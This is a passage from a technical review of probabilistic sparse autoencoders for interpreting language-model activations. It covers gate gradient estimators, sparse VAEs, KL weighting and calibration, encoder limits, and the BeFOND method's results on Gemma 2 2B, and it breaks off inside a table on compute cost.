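To train the encoder, we need to know how a small change in r would affect the expected reconstruction loss. For a single gate, this derivative is the loss with the gate on minus the loss with it off. In the example, it is 0.53 − 8 = −7.47, so raising r lowers the expected loss. Computing both losses for every gate on every input is impractical in a model with thousands of gates. Differentiating through the sampled gate doesn't work either, because g jumps from 0 to 1 and has a slope of zero everywhere else.

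The score-function estimator multiplies the loss of the sampled code by the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled gate. Its average equals the true gradient, but it can be extremely noisy. Suppose x has 1,000 entries, so noise in the other entries adds about 500 to the loss, and r is 0.01. The estimate then has a standard deviation of about 5,000 around its mean of −7.47. Subtracting a typical loss before multiplying removes most of this noise, but each gate's signal still depends on the sampled values of all the other gates.

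The Concrete relaxation, which Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh introduced, replaces the jump with a smooth curve. Tonolini and colleagues use a similar gate, the sigmoid of c(u − 1 + r), and raise the steepness c from 50 to 200 during training. The gradients are much less noisy but belong to a different model, in which gates can be partly open. The difference is largest for rare latents. With r = 0.01 and c = 50, the gate never opens beyond 0.62, and its average value is 0.019, almost twice r. With c = 200, the maximum is 0.88 and the average is 0.011. Raising c reduces this bias, but the gradient's standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of c.

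The hard-concrete gate of Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma stretches a Concrete gate slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clips it back. Some draws are exactly zero, while those between 0 and 1 still have a gradient. The bias from partly open gates remains. The gate's parameter is also no longer its inclusion probability. With the usual settings, a parameter that would turn a binary gate on half the time makes the hard-concrete gate nonzero 83% of the time. The inclusion probability has a simple formula, so this is a problem only if someone reads the parameter as that probability.

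A straight-through estimator uses the binary gate g to compute the reconstruction but a substitute slope to compute the gradient. The simplest version sets the slope of g with respect to r to 1. With r = 0.01 in the example, its average gradient is −14.3 instead of −7.47. Because of this bias, training settles at a probability of r = 0.58 instead of 0.81, if m and s keep their correct values.

Solomon and colleagues combine a binary gate with the slope of a sigmoid (c = 50). For a squared-error cost, this removes nearly all the bias when r is not close to 0 or 1. At r = 0.01, the average gradient is −7.27. The method also increases the variance, because most draws fall where the sigmoid is flat and contribute almost nothing, while a few contribute a lot.

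### How existing models differ

A rectified Gaussian can avoid the gate problem. *A Structured Variational Auto-encoder for Learning Deep Hierarchies of Sparse Features* (Salimans, 2016) uses this distribution, setting each coefficient to max(m + sε, 0), where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Negative draws become exact zeros, and the result has a usable gradient with respect to m and s without any relaxation. The inclusion probability is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

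But the same two numbers must now describe both whether a latent is on and how strong it is. For a score of 3 in the one-latent example, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.15 that the latent is on, with a strength of 2.7 ± 0.95 if it is. A rectified Gaussian with the same probability and average strength has a spread of 2.3, and its most likely strengths are near zero, so it can't represent a latent that is probably off but clearly above zero if on.

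Salimans stacked four layers of such latents, with 50 to 300 per layer, and trained the model on images of handwritten digits. The encoder samples the layers from the top down, so its posterior keeps the dependence between layers, although latents within a layer are independent given the layer above. The ELBO on test images was −92.5 nats, comparable to that of VAEs with a single layer of random latents.

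Jonathan Pillow's group trained a sparse-coding VAE on patches of natural images. It stays closer to classical sparse coding, with a linear decoder, more latents than pixels and a continuous sparse prior. Because the prior is continuous, every inclusion probability is 1.

Tonolini and colleagues used spike-and-slab distributions for both the prior and the posterior. They tested the model on artificial drawings of faces, in which a mouth, eyes, a hat and a bow tie each appeared independently with probability 0.5. In total, 18 numbers controlled the shapes and positions of these parts. Given 60 latents, the model used 20 and mostly assigned separate groups of them to separate parts, while a VAE with a Gaussian prior spread the parts over many latents.

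They interpret r as the probability that a feature is present but did not check this, even though they knew which parts each drawing contained. Their prior makes the interpretation doubtful. A classifier uses each image to select one of several learned priors (20 in at least some of the experiments), so the same evidence can count twice, in the prior and in the likelihood. They also deliberately set the target activation rate to 0.01, although each part appeared in half of the drawings.

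VAEase, from *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses a Gaussian prior and posterior, with no spike. The decoder receives each sampled coefficient multiplied by 1 − s. When a latent is not useful, its posterior reverts to the prior, where s = 1, so the decoder receives zero. When a latent is useful, s is close to zero and the coefficient passes through almost unchanged. On artificial data from three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents, compared with 10, 11 and 8 for an L1-penalised SAE and 13 each for an ordinary VAE. Lu and colleagues also tested it on images, text embeddings and language-model activations. The value 1 − s measures how precisely the encoder specifies a coefficient, not the probability that the coefficient is nonzero. In the limit that their theorems cover, s is almost always close to 0 or 1, so each latent is either clearly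 on or clearly off.

vsPAIR, the model of Solomon and colleagues, recovers a clean image from a damaged or indirect measurement. It trains a sparse VAE on clean images and an ordinary VAE on measurements, along with a network that predicts the first model's r, m and s from the second's outputs. On handwritten digits with missing patches, it used about 39 of 784 latents per image.

| Model | Prior | Encoder's distribution | Data | Test of uncertainty |
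|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans | Layers of rectified Gaussians | Rectified Gaussian | Digits | None |
| Tonolini and colleagues | Spike-and-slab, selected per input | Spike-and-slab | Drawings, photographs, clothing, motion sensors | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Gaussian | Gaussian, with s as a gate | Artificial data, images, text, language-model activations | None; counted active latents |
| Solomon and colleagues | Spike-and-slab with a learned rate | Spike-and-slab | Digits, medical scans, heat simulations | Variance of reconstructions against their error |

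Only Solomon and colleagues examined uncertainty, and they tested it on the reconstructed images rather than the activation probabilities. On the digits, images with a higher predicted variance tended to have larger errors, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.67 for the three probabilistic models. But the predicted variances ranged from 0.005 to 0.03, while the squared errors reached 0.16, so the models were overconfident. Solomon and colleagues state that they do not aim for calibrated uncertainty. In the digit experiment, they added a penalty that pushes predicted activation probabilities away from 0.5, which discourages intermediate probabilities even when it is uncertain whether a feature is active.

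### Posterior collapse

The KL term for a latent is zero when the encoder returns the prior regardless of the input x. If the decoder isn't yet making good use of that latent, returning the prior is the quickest way to raise the ELBO, but the latent then carries no information about x that the decoder could learn to use. This failure is called posterior collapse. Tonolini and colleagues describe a variant of this collapse in spike-and-slab models with a low prior rate, where a few latents carry nearly all the information and the rest are off for almost every input.

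An encoder can fail by outputting inclusion probabilities that barely change between inputs. In the medical scan experiment, Solomon and colleagues predicted these probabilities for 1,600 test images. Their standard deviation across images, averaged over the latents, was 0.008, compared with 0.178 for the predicted means. Most latents had a probability near 0.3 or 1 whatever the image showed. A calibration test might not reveal this problem, because constant probabilities can be calibrated.

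Tonolini and colleagues counter collapse with a warm-up. In one experiment, they fixed every slab at mean 0 and variance 1 for the first 15,000 training steps, so the encoder could transmit information only through which latents were on. They then gradually let the means and variances vary over the next 5,000 steps. Solomon and colleagues left out this warm-up and the input-dependent prior, which they think is probably why their activation probabilities hardly varied.

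### Changing the weight of the KL term

Many VAEs multiply the KL term by a weight β. Researchers choose a weight above 1 to make latents more interpretable, or below 1 to get sharper reconstructions. For a binary latent, the effect on the inclusion probability follows from a short calculation. Let e be the evidence, meaning the increase in the log-likelihood of x when the latent switches from off to on with all others held fixed. The encoder's best r minimises

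β[r ln(r/π) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − π))] − re

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(r/(1 − r)) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + e/β

With β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With any other β, the model divides the evidence by β but leaves the prior odds unchanged. Vafaii and colleagues show that, in general, the optimum is proportional to prior × likelihood^(1/β).

The weight on the KL term in the training loss changes the probabilities the encoder learns. For a binary latent with strength 3, a prior rate of 0.01 and noise of 1, a score of 2 should give an inclusion probability of 0.04, but a weight of 0.1 raises it above 0.9999. A score of 4 should give 0.95, but a weight of 4 lowers it to 0.06. Over many inputs, when the weight is 0.1, only 18% of the latents assigned a probability above 0.9 are active, compared with 96% when the weight is 1.

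With Gaussian noise, dividing the evidence by the weight β has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the noise variance by β. The output is therefore the correct posterior for a model with a different noise level, and a weight other than 1 can help if the original noise level was wrong. But researchers rarely choose the weight for this reason. Solomon and colleagues fix the decoder's variance at 1 and use weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 1 in different experiments, looking for a balance between sparse codes and sharp images.

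Vafaii and colleagues' iterative method, BeFOND, departs from Bayes' rule in a second way. It uses the result of each step as the prior for the next, so the likelihood counts at every step but the initial prior counts only once. Their largest test on artificial data used a weight of 1.6 and 200 steps. If every step found its exact optimum, the final result would be the same as if the input had been observed 125 times. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that repeating an observation adds no new measurement and that their procedure is not ordinary conditioning. The outputs may still rank latents well, but they are not posterior probabilities under the stated model.

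### The amortisation gap

Even with a weight of 1 and no collapse, an encoder's output can differ from the exact posterior for two reasons. First, independent latents can't represent the exact posterior. In the earlier two-latent example, the best independent approximation is 0.55 nats away from it, and a perfect encoder would have the same error. Second, the encoder has to produce good values for every input with one set of weights. The additional loss from this is called the amortisation gap. Researchers can measure it by starting from the encoder's output for one input, optimising r, m and s for that input alone, and recording how much the ELBO improves.

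Standard SAEs have the same problem with point estimates. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity must have an amortisation gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. Their theorem assumes a dictionary from which an unrestricted search could recover the correct code, so the gap comes from the encoder rather than from missing information.

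A ReLU encoder can be unable to compute the correct code even when there is only one. Suppose three dictionary vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and at most two are active, with positive coefficients. Every x then has exactly one correct code, which uses the two vectors on either side of it. Let w be the encoder's weights for the first latent. For that latent to be correct when the first and second vectors are active, w·d₁ must be 1 and w·d₂ must be 0. For it to be correct when the first and third are active, w·d₃ must also be 0. But d₃ = −d₁ − d₂, so the first two conditions make w·d₃ equal −1, and no w can satisfy all three.

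The theorem covers all sparse codes at once, so it does not contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can succeed on particular distributions. O'Neill and colleagues also tested encoders on artificial data, mostly with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. Networks with a hidden layer and methods that optimise each code separately recovered the codes substantially more accurately, with little extra computation.

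A better encoder doesn't necessarily compensate for a bad dictionary, though. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Vitória Barin-Pacela and others in which keeping an SAE's learned dictionary but replacing its encoder with iterative inference did not close the gap in feature recovery.

### Why one projection is not enough

Vafaii and colleagues proved in October 2026 that no single projection of x gives exact inclusion probabilities when dictionary vectors overlap, which extends the argument from codes to probabilities. The result applies to binary latents with independent priors and Gaussian noise, and to encoders that compute each latent's output as f(w·x + b), where f can be any function of one number.

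For two latents and noise of 1, the proof looks at how the exact log-odds of the first latent change as x moves. Their gradient, the direction in which they rise fastest, is

d₁ + [S(h₂ − d₁·d₂) − S(h₂)]d₂

where S is the sigmoid function and h₂, as before, is the log-odds of the second latent when the first is off. The bracket changes with h₂, so the gradient's direction changes with x, as in the two-latent example. But f(w·x + b) doesn't change when x moves perpendicular to w, so its gradient can only ever point along w. The two can't be equal everywhere.

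With more latents, the gradient is d₁ plus a multiple of every other dictionary vector. Each multiple measures how much switching on the first latent changes the probability that the other latent is active. Very far from the origin in a typical direction, x determines whether each other latent is active, regardless of the first. All the multiples then vanish, so w would have to be parallel to d₁. Vafaii and colleagues then move x far away in a direction perpendicular to one overlapping dictionary vector. That vector's latent stays uncertain while x determines the remaining ones, so the gradient is not always parallel to d₁, which contradicts the requirement on w.

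The error can be large for the earlier pair of vectors with length 3 and cosine 0.9. For the input midway between them, the first latent has an inclusion probability of 0.43. Moving the input two noise standard deviations perpendicular to d₁ raises this to 0.71 in one direction and lowers it to 0.07 in the other. An encoder with weights along d₁ would give the same output for all three inputs.

With less overlap, the error can be small. Vafaii and colleagues give an example in which rain wets both a lawn and a roof, a sprinkler wets only the lawn, and each cause has a prior probability of 0.1. They compared the exact posterior with the best possible independent approximation and with the best encoder they could fit that uses one projection per latent.

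| Wet lawn, and a roof that is | Cause | Exact | Best independent | Best single projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between dry and wet | Rain | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Halfway between dry and wet | Sprinkler | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Wet | Rain | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Wet | Sprinkler | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Averaged over all inputs, the single-projection encoder was 0.022 nats from the exact posterior, and the independent approximation was 0.009 nats from it. The proposition shows that an encoder can't be exact on all possible x, some of which would never occur, so it doesn't establish a minimum error on real activation vectors.

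The result covers ReLU SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs, and gated SAEs whose on/off decision and strength share the same weights. It also covers BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which choose the highest scores across a whole batch during training, if they use a fixed threshold afterwards. The same limit applies to a sparse VAE with binary latents if its encoder has no hidden layer.

The proposition does not cover TopK SAEs, because a latent's output depends on how its score ranks among all the others, and therefore on many projections of x. This does not make their outputs correct probabilities. Latents should explain each other away only when their dictionary vectors overlap, but a TopK encoder drops a latent when enough others score higher, even if those latents' dictionary vectors are perpendicular to its own and so provide no evidence about whether it is active.

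Encoders with hidden layers, like those of Tonolini and colleagues, also combine several projections. Iterative inference is another way around the limit. Vafaii and colleagues prove that a version of their method with a fixed prior and a KL weight of 1 eventually beats every single-projection encoder on average. For a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions, all of the same length, the proof requires that length to be less than twice the noise level. When the length is twice the noise level and the prior rate is 0.01, only about 10% of active latents have a probability above one half, even under the exact posterior. The guarantee no longer applies to stronger features, for which the independent approximation can have several competing solutions, as in the two-latent example.

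## Probabilistic sparse autoencoders on language-model activations

The most direct way to make a TopK SAE probabilistic is to add the missing parts of a VAE. For each latent, the encoder outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian and samples a coefficient from it. The model keeps the k largest samples. The loss includes a KL term that pulls every Gaussian towards a standard normal prior. In August 2025, Baker, Li and colleagues described a version of this model, the variational SAE, with every variance fixed at 1. They expected the noise to make each feature occupy a region around its direction, so that training would push features apart and organise the dictionary better.

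Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested variational SAEs on a one-layer language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. Their SAEs had 2,048 latents, of which k = 256 (one in eight) were active on each token. For the main comparisons, they trained each configuration 13 times from different random seeds. To compare two configurations, they pooled the 26 results, split them at random into two groups four million times, and counted how often a random split produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

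### Fixed variance removes the randomness

The KL divergence of one latent's Gaussian from the prior is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which reduces to ½μ² when σ is fixed at 1. The released code also skips the random draw when the variance is fixed, so the encoder is deterministic and gives no measure of uncertainty. The fixed-variance model is therefore a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores.

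Baker and Li confirmed this by comparing the variational SAE with a TopK SAE that had an explicit L2 penalty. Given the same weights and data, the two training programs computed the same loss to within three parts in ten million, but the trained models differed by far more than the variation between seeds. Five implementation details caused the difference, including the initial length of the dictionary vectors and the distribution of the initial weights. With two of the five still unmatched, the models explained 0.828 and 0.846 of the variance of the activation vectors. With all five matched, the gap shrank to 0.0003. Someone comparing a probabilistic SAE with a standard one can therefore mistake an effect of the set-up code for an effect of the probabilities.

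The L2 penalty changes the dictionary, but not as hoped, because it favours spreading one feature over several latents. A single latent with coefficient c has a penalty of ½c², while two latents with the same direction and coefficients of c/2 together have a penalty of only ¼c². In the plain TopK SAE, 75% of latents were active at less than a tenth of the average rate. With the penalty, almost none were that inactive, but the variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.846.

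Benchmarks of feature quality did not settle whether this was an improvement. Baker and Li scored one fixed-variance model, trained on Pythia-70M, on two tests that remove selected latents and measure how classifiers respond. After they equalised the number of latents in use, the model did better than its TopK baseline on one test (0.102 against 0.020) and worse on the other (0.106 against 0.191). They point to a later audit in which David Chanin recommends against using either test.

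### Noise before the selection step

When the encoder learns σ and draws samples, the variance explained falls from 0.900 to 0.329 with a KL weight of 0.0001, and to zero by a weight of 0.01. Removing the KL term raises it only from 0.329 to 0.351, which recovers 3.9% of the drop. Baker and Li attribute the other 96.1% to sampling.

TopK keeps only the 256 highest scores, so noise changes which coefficients reach the decoder as well as how strong they are. In an ordinary VAE, noise only slightly changes the strength of each coefficient. In a trained TopK SAE without noise, the 256th and 257th scores typically differ by 0.0001. The smallest noise the program allows has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is hundreds of times as large. The encoder can't overcome this by raising all its scores, because the dictionary vectors have a fixed length of one and larger coefficients would overshoot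 the activation vector.

To measure the effect, Baker and Li passed the same tokens through one trained model twice, changing only the random draws. This model started training with a noise level of 0.22 and explained 0.471 of the variance, so it worked better than the one that explained 0.329. They compared the two sets of selected latents by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.109, or about 50 shared latents out of 256. Two random sets would share 32, for an overlap of 0.067. Only 29% of the latents selected in one pass were among the 256 with the highest means, and 24% had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of noise.

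Baker and Li repeated the measurement at several noise levels, and also for a JumpReLU version with a target of 256 active latents.

| Starting noise | TopK: variance explained | TopK: overlap | JumpReLU: active latents | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
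| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |

For TopK, reconstruction and overlap both improved as the noise shrank, but even at the lowest noise level two passes shared fewer than half of their active latents. BatchTopK, which ranks scores across a whole batch of tokens, behaved similarly. JumpReLU's selections were much more stable, because each latent only has to pass its own threshold and can't be displaced by noise in another latent's score. But noise changed the number of active latents, and where that number stayed near the target, more noise still worsened reconstruction while hardly changing the overlap, so stable selection is not enough for good reconstruction.

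The KL term also conflicts with TopK because it covers all 2,048 latents, including the 1,792 that the decoder never receives. For a latent that carries no information, this term is lowest at μ = 0 and σ = 1. If all 1,792 reached that point, about 240 of them would have sampled values above 1.5 in magnitude on any given token, nearly enough to fill the 256 places. This probably explains why a larger KL weight worsened the results. VAEase, from Lu and colleagues, avoids the conflict by silencing very noisy latents. They reported sparser codes than comparable SAEs and VAEs without worse reconstruction, in domains that included language-model activations.

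A user of the variational SAE could run the encoder many times on the same activation vector and count how often each latent is selected. Although these frequencies would resemble inclusion probabilities, they would mostly reflect the noise that the encoder adds, not how ambiguous the activation vector is. A latent's σ isn't an inclusion probability either, since a Gaussian has no spike at zero.

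All these experiments used one small language model, one layer, one dictionary size and one value of k. With fewer active latents, the gap at the cutoff might be wider and the scrambling less severe.

### Putting the randomness in a gate

Baker and Li propose applying noise to the choice of which latents are active instead of to their coefficients. One option is the hard-concrete gate, where a random gate determines whether a latent is active and a separate output sets its strength. Another is to perturb the scores many times, average the resulting selections, and train on the average, which changes smoothly with the scores even though each selection changes abruptly. They also suggest a prior with some probability at exactly zero, such as a spike-and-slab.

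Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, add random gates to a TopK SAE. The gates follow the Binary Concrete distribution, a smooth version of a coin flip. If an encoder outputs log-odds ℓ for a latent, and u is a random number between 0 and 1, such a gate has the value

gate = S((ℓ + ln u − ln(1 − u))/t)

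where S is the sigmoid function and t is a temperature. The gate exceeds one half with probability S(ℓ), and at low temperatures it is nearly always close to 0 or 1. A latent with ℓ = −2 would still open past one half on 12% of draws. An ordinary TopK encoder sends no reconstruction gradient to latents it doesn't select, so some of them stop learning and never activate again. Random gates give such latents an occasional chance to contribute and receive a gradient.

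Li and colleagues improved the trade-off between sparsity and SAE quality on GPT-2 and Qwen3 when few latents were active, and kept more of the dictionary in use. They describe the coefficients of existing SAEs as uncalibrated and report that their own correlate more strongly with confidence that the feature is present.

Correlation is a weaker property than calibration. Suppose a method outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for four groups of tokens, and the feature is present in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of them. The outputs correlate perfectly with the true frequencies but are ten times too high. They can still rank tokens, but converting them to probabilities requires a set of tokens already labeled for whether the feature is present.

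Whether a gate's own probability approximates an inclusion probability depends on the loss. Suppose training minimises the expected reconstruction loss plus a fixed price λ for each open gate, as in the original use of hard-concrete gates. For one binary gate with probability r, with everything else held fixed, the expected total is

r × (loss when open + λ) + (1 − r) × (loss when closed)

This is linear in r, so the best value is 0 or 1 unless both give the same loss. The KL term of a spike-and-slab or binary model makes the loss nonlinear in r. For a binary latent, the KL term equals r ln((1 − π)/π) minus the entropy of r, plus a constant. The first part is again a fixed penalty per open gate. The entropy, −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), is largest when r is one half, and subtracting it from the loss makes intermediate probabilities optimal.

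The difference matters most for borderline scores. For a binary latent with strength 3, a prior rate of 0.01 and noise of 1, Bayes' rule gives an inclusion probability of 0.48 at a score of 3.0 and 0.55 at a score of 3.1. With the equivalent fixed penalty of 4.6 and no entropy term, the optimal gate probabilities are 0 and 1 respectively. Random gates trained this way can make learning easier, but their probabilities can still end up at 0 or 1, as with an ordinary threshold.

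### BeFOND: binary latents without an encoder

BeFOND, the iterative method of Vafaii and colleagues, comes closest to the Bayesian calculation. Each latent is either off or on at full strength, with its own prior rate, and the decoder is linear with Gaussian noise. There is no encoder. For every activation vector, the program adjusts one number per latent, the log-odds uᵢ that it is on, and rᵢ = S(uᵢ) is the approximate inclusion probability. (*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also restricts latents to 0 and 1, but its values are fixed decisions and not probabilities.)

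Vafaii and colleagues allow a different noise level for each entry of x. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, and β is the weight on the KL term, latent i changes at the rate

[dᵢ·x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ rⱼ dᵢ·dⱼ]/σ² − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰)

where the sum covers every latent except i, and uᵢ⁰ is the log-odds under the prior. The bracket is the evidence from the mean-field update, including the sum that makes overlapping latents compete. The last term pulls the latent back towards its prior rate.

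With β = 1 and a fixed prior, setting this rate to zero gives exactly the mean-field update. BeFOND can therefore settle at the same points as mean-field inference, including the overconfident ones in the two-latent example, though it approaches them differently. Ordinary gradient descent on the log-odds multiplies each latent's update by rᵢ(1 − rᵢ), so a latent at a probability of 0.01 responds about 25 times more slowly than one at 0.5. BeFOND cancels this factor by using the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities.

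Learning follows the same principle. The learning rule for the dictionary moves it towards the least-squares solution from the M-step of EM, with the averages computed as if latents were independent given x. The rule also compensates for latents that are rarely active. The prior rates move towards the average rᵢ, and the noise levels move towards the expected squared error. None of these updates requires backpropagating gradients through the inference steps.

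Tests on artificial data support the competition term. Vafaii and colleagues removed all interactions between latents and found that the learned dictionary matched the true one less well as features overlapped more. Restoring only the interactions that suppress other latents reversed much of this decline. When they restored only the interactions that excite other latents, nearly all latents became active.

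The values of rᵢ for a language model still can't be read directly as inclusion probabilities, because BeFOND counts the same evidence repeatedly, as the previous section explained. If each of the ten steps used on Gemma 2 2B reached its optimum with β = 1, a latent with no competitors would end up as overconfident as if the KL term had a weight of 0.1. In practice, each step moves only part of the way to its optimum, which reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

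Binary latents cause a separate problem when features vary in strength. Suppose a feature has a dictionary vector of length 3 and a prior rate of 0.01, and the model assumes noise of 1. If an input contains only this feature, at 0.8 times its usual strength and with no actual noise, the binary model gives the feature a probability of 0.13 of being present. At 1.2 times its usual strength, the probability is 0.85. Both numbers are correct under the model's assumption that strength never varies. When strength does vary, rᵢ reflects both whether the feature is present and how strong it is.

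### What BeFOND gained on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on 50 million activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents. They first rescaled the activations so that every direction had equal variance. They compared BeFOND with three methods trained on the same amount of data: BatchTopK SAEs, Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size), and a mean-field method that also infers each code iteratively. They also evaluated the published Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs, the largest of which Google DeepMind had trained on 8 billion tokens.

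BeFOND's largest gains came on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether intervening on latents can change one attribute of something the model represents, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. The score averages success at the intended change and preservation of the other attributes. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827, BatchTopK 0.748 and Gemma Scope 0.756. BeFOND improved on BatchTopK by about eight percentage points on each component. Its smallest dictionary scored 0.786, higher than the largest BatchTopK dictionary.

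The other main test was sparse probing, which used 113 classification tasks to measure how well a simple classifier detects a concept from a few latents. With one latent and the largest dictionary, BeFOND's accuracy was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for both Matryoshka BatchTopK and Gemma Scope. This lead of 1.5 points is small but well outside the variation between training runs, which was about 0.2 points for each method. With the smallest dictionary, of 16,384 latents, BeFOND led Matryoshka by only about 0.3 points. From there to the largest dictionary, BeFOND gained 1.8 points and Matryoshka about 0.6. With five latents per classifier, the differences in accuracy were smaller. On other measures of the same classifiers, including how well they rank positive examples above negative ones, the order of the methods changed with dictionary size.

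BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-latent accuracy after about 6 million training tokens, less than a thousandth of the data Gemma Scope used. It did not necessarily need less computing time, since it updates every code repeatedly. Gemma Scope also kept its own preprocessing, so the two sets of SAEs did not receive identical inputs.

The mean-field baseline makes the same independence assumption as BeFOND and took more inference steps, but it scored 0.685 on RAVEL, below BatchTopK, and 0.751 on single-latent probing, below Matryoshka. Replacing an encoder with approximate Bayesian inference was therefore not enough to improve the features. BeFOND changed both the inference steps and the dictionary updates, and the Gemma comparison doesn't separate their effects.

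Earlier work found similar results. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment by Chanin with matching pursuit, which adds latents one at a time to explain what remains of the input. Matching pursuit reconstructed Gemma 2 2B activations better than standard encoders but did worse on sparse probing. In another study they cite, refining the codes of a trained BatchTopK SAE improved reconstruction but hardly changed the probing scores.

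Neither Gemma benchmark tests whether rᵢ is a calibrated probability. One measures a classifier's accuracy, which, as with S3C, is not evidence of calibration, and the other, RAVEL, measures the effects of interventions. Calibration is easier to check on the artificial data, where the true activations are known. In a test on this data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, BeFOND beat the baselines on F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true activations detected. But F1 depends only on whether each output is above or below a cutoff. An output just above the cutoff counts the same as one at 0.99, so a method could have the best F1 and still be badly overconfident.

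### Priors in which latents depend on each other

The variational SAE and BeFOND both assume that latents are independent under the prior. The research programme that produced the variational SAE originally aimed to build correlations between features into the prior. In June 2025, toy experiments from that programme compared an L1-penalised SAE with VAEs whose Gaussian priors were either independent or had a learned covariance matrix. Each case used 10,000 artificial vectors, and in some cases the features had correlations of 0.8 or −0.8.

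In six cases with 32 latents each, the VAE's reconstruction error was 22% to 33% lower than the SAE's. The VAE also used 12 to 15 latents, compared with the SAE's 8 to 12, which may account for some of the improvement. The reported numbers measure reconstruction and sparsity, not how many of the true feature directions each model found.

A Gaussian prior also can't identify correlated features from the data alone. With dictionary D, prior covariance C and noise variance σ², the activation vectors have a Gaussian distribution with covariance DCDᵀ + σ²I, so any other D and C with the same product DCDᵀ fit equally well. For example, two perpendicular features of equal variance with a correlation of 0.8 produce the same data distribution as two independent features whose vectors have a cosine of 0.62. No amount of data can distinguish these two cases. Treating latents as independent in the approximate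 posterior may favour one of these solutions, but that preference would come from an approximation made for convenience, not from the data.

Sparsity can break the tie. When a feature is usually off, the inputs where it is active alone lie along its direction, so a learner can find that direction from them. This is a reason to combine correlations with a spike-and-slab prior instead of a Gaussian one.

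Feature hierarchies are a natural application for probabilistic SAEs. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that larger SAEs often split a general latent, such as one for scientists, into narrower ones for Einstein or Turing. They mention a paper by Andrew Mack and others, *Probabilistic sparse auto-encoders learn hierarchical features*, which represents such relations as a directed graph. It was still under review in early 2026.

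Suppose the scientist latent is active on 5% of tokens, and the Einstein latent is active on a fifth of those and no others, or 1% of all tokens. With noise of 1 and a slab of 3, as in the one-latent example, a score of 3 for Einstein gives an inclusion probability of 0.16 under an independent prior. Under the hierarchical prior, the probability is 0.82 if the scientist latent is known to be active and zero if it is known to be inactive. An active Einstein latent also implies that the scientist latent is active. Under an independent prior, if their dictionary vectors overlap, an active Einstein latent would instead make the scientist latent less probable, because Einstein would already account for the input.

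## The cost of inference with very large dictionaries

BeFOND could use 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B because it treats them as independent given the input. An exact posterior also records which latents are active together, and the space this takes grows much faster than the dictionary. There are about 10¹⁴⁶ possible sets of 50 active latents in a dictionary of 16,384, and more than 10²²¹ in one of 524,288. No computer can list that many, so practical methods store a summary of the posterior.

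One possible summary of the posterior is its covariance, which describes whether each pair of latents tends to be active together or to replace each other. For 524,288 latents, the covariance matrix has about 2.7 × 10¹¹ entries per token. At four bytes each, they take up 1.1 terabytes, nearly all the memory of eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but that is still far too much. Storing just the inclusion probabilities takes 2.1 megabytes per token, or 105 terabytes for 50 million tokens.

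Most of these numbers are close to zero and can be left out. If the inclusion probabilities for a token sum to 100, at most 1,000 latents can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and their covariance matrix fits in 4 megabytes. Vafaii and colleagues used a higher cutoff in their Gemma tests, setting every probability of 0.5 or less to zero. That rule would discard both latents in the earlier two-latent example.

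Learning the dictionary causes a similar memory problem, because the least-squares update in EM needs the average of zzᵀ, which has as many entries as the covariance. BeFOND never builds this matrix. For a batch of 4,096 inputs, the matrix equals a diagonal part plus the product of a 524,288 × 4,096 matrix and its transpose, so BeFOND can work with 128 times fewer numbers. BeFOND also avoids backpropagating through the inference steps, which would require storing at least 137 gigabytes of intermediate results for 16 steps on one batch.

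### Operations per token

Multiplying the dictionary by a vector takes one multiplication and one addition per dictionary entry. For a dictionary with 2,304 rows and 524,288 columns, that is 2.4 billion operations. Each BeFOND step needs two of these matrix-vector products, one to compute the reconstruction and one to compare it with every dictionary vector. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, and its forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 5.2 billion per token.

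| Method | Billions of operations, 16,384 latents | Billions of operations, 524,288 latents | Equivalent forward passes, 524,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder and decoder | 0.15 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
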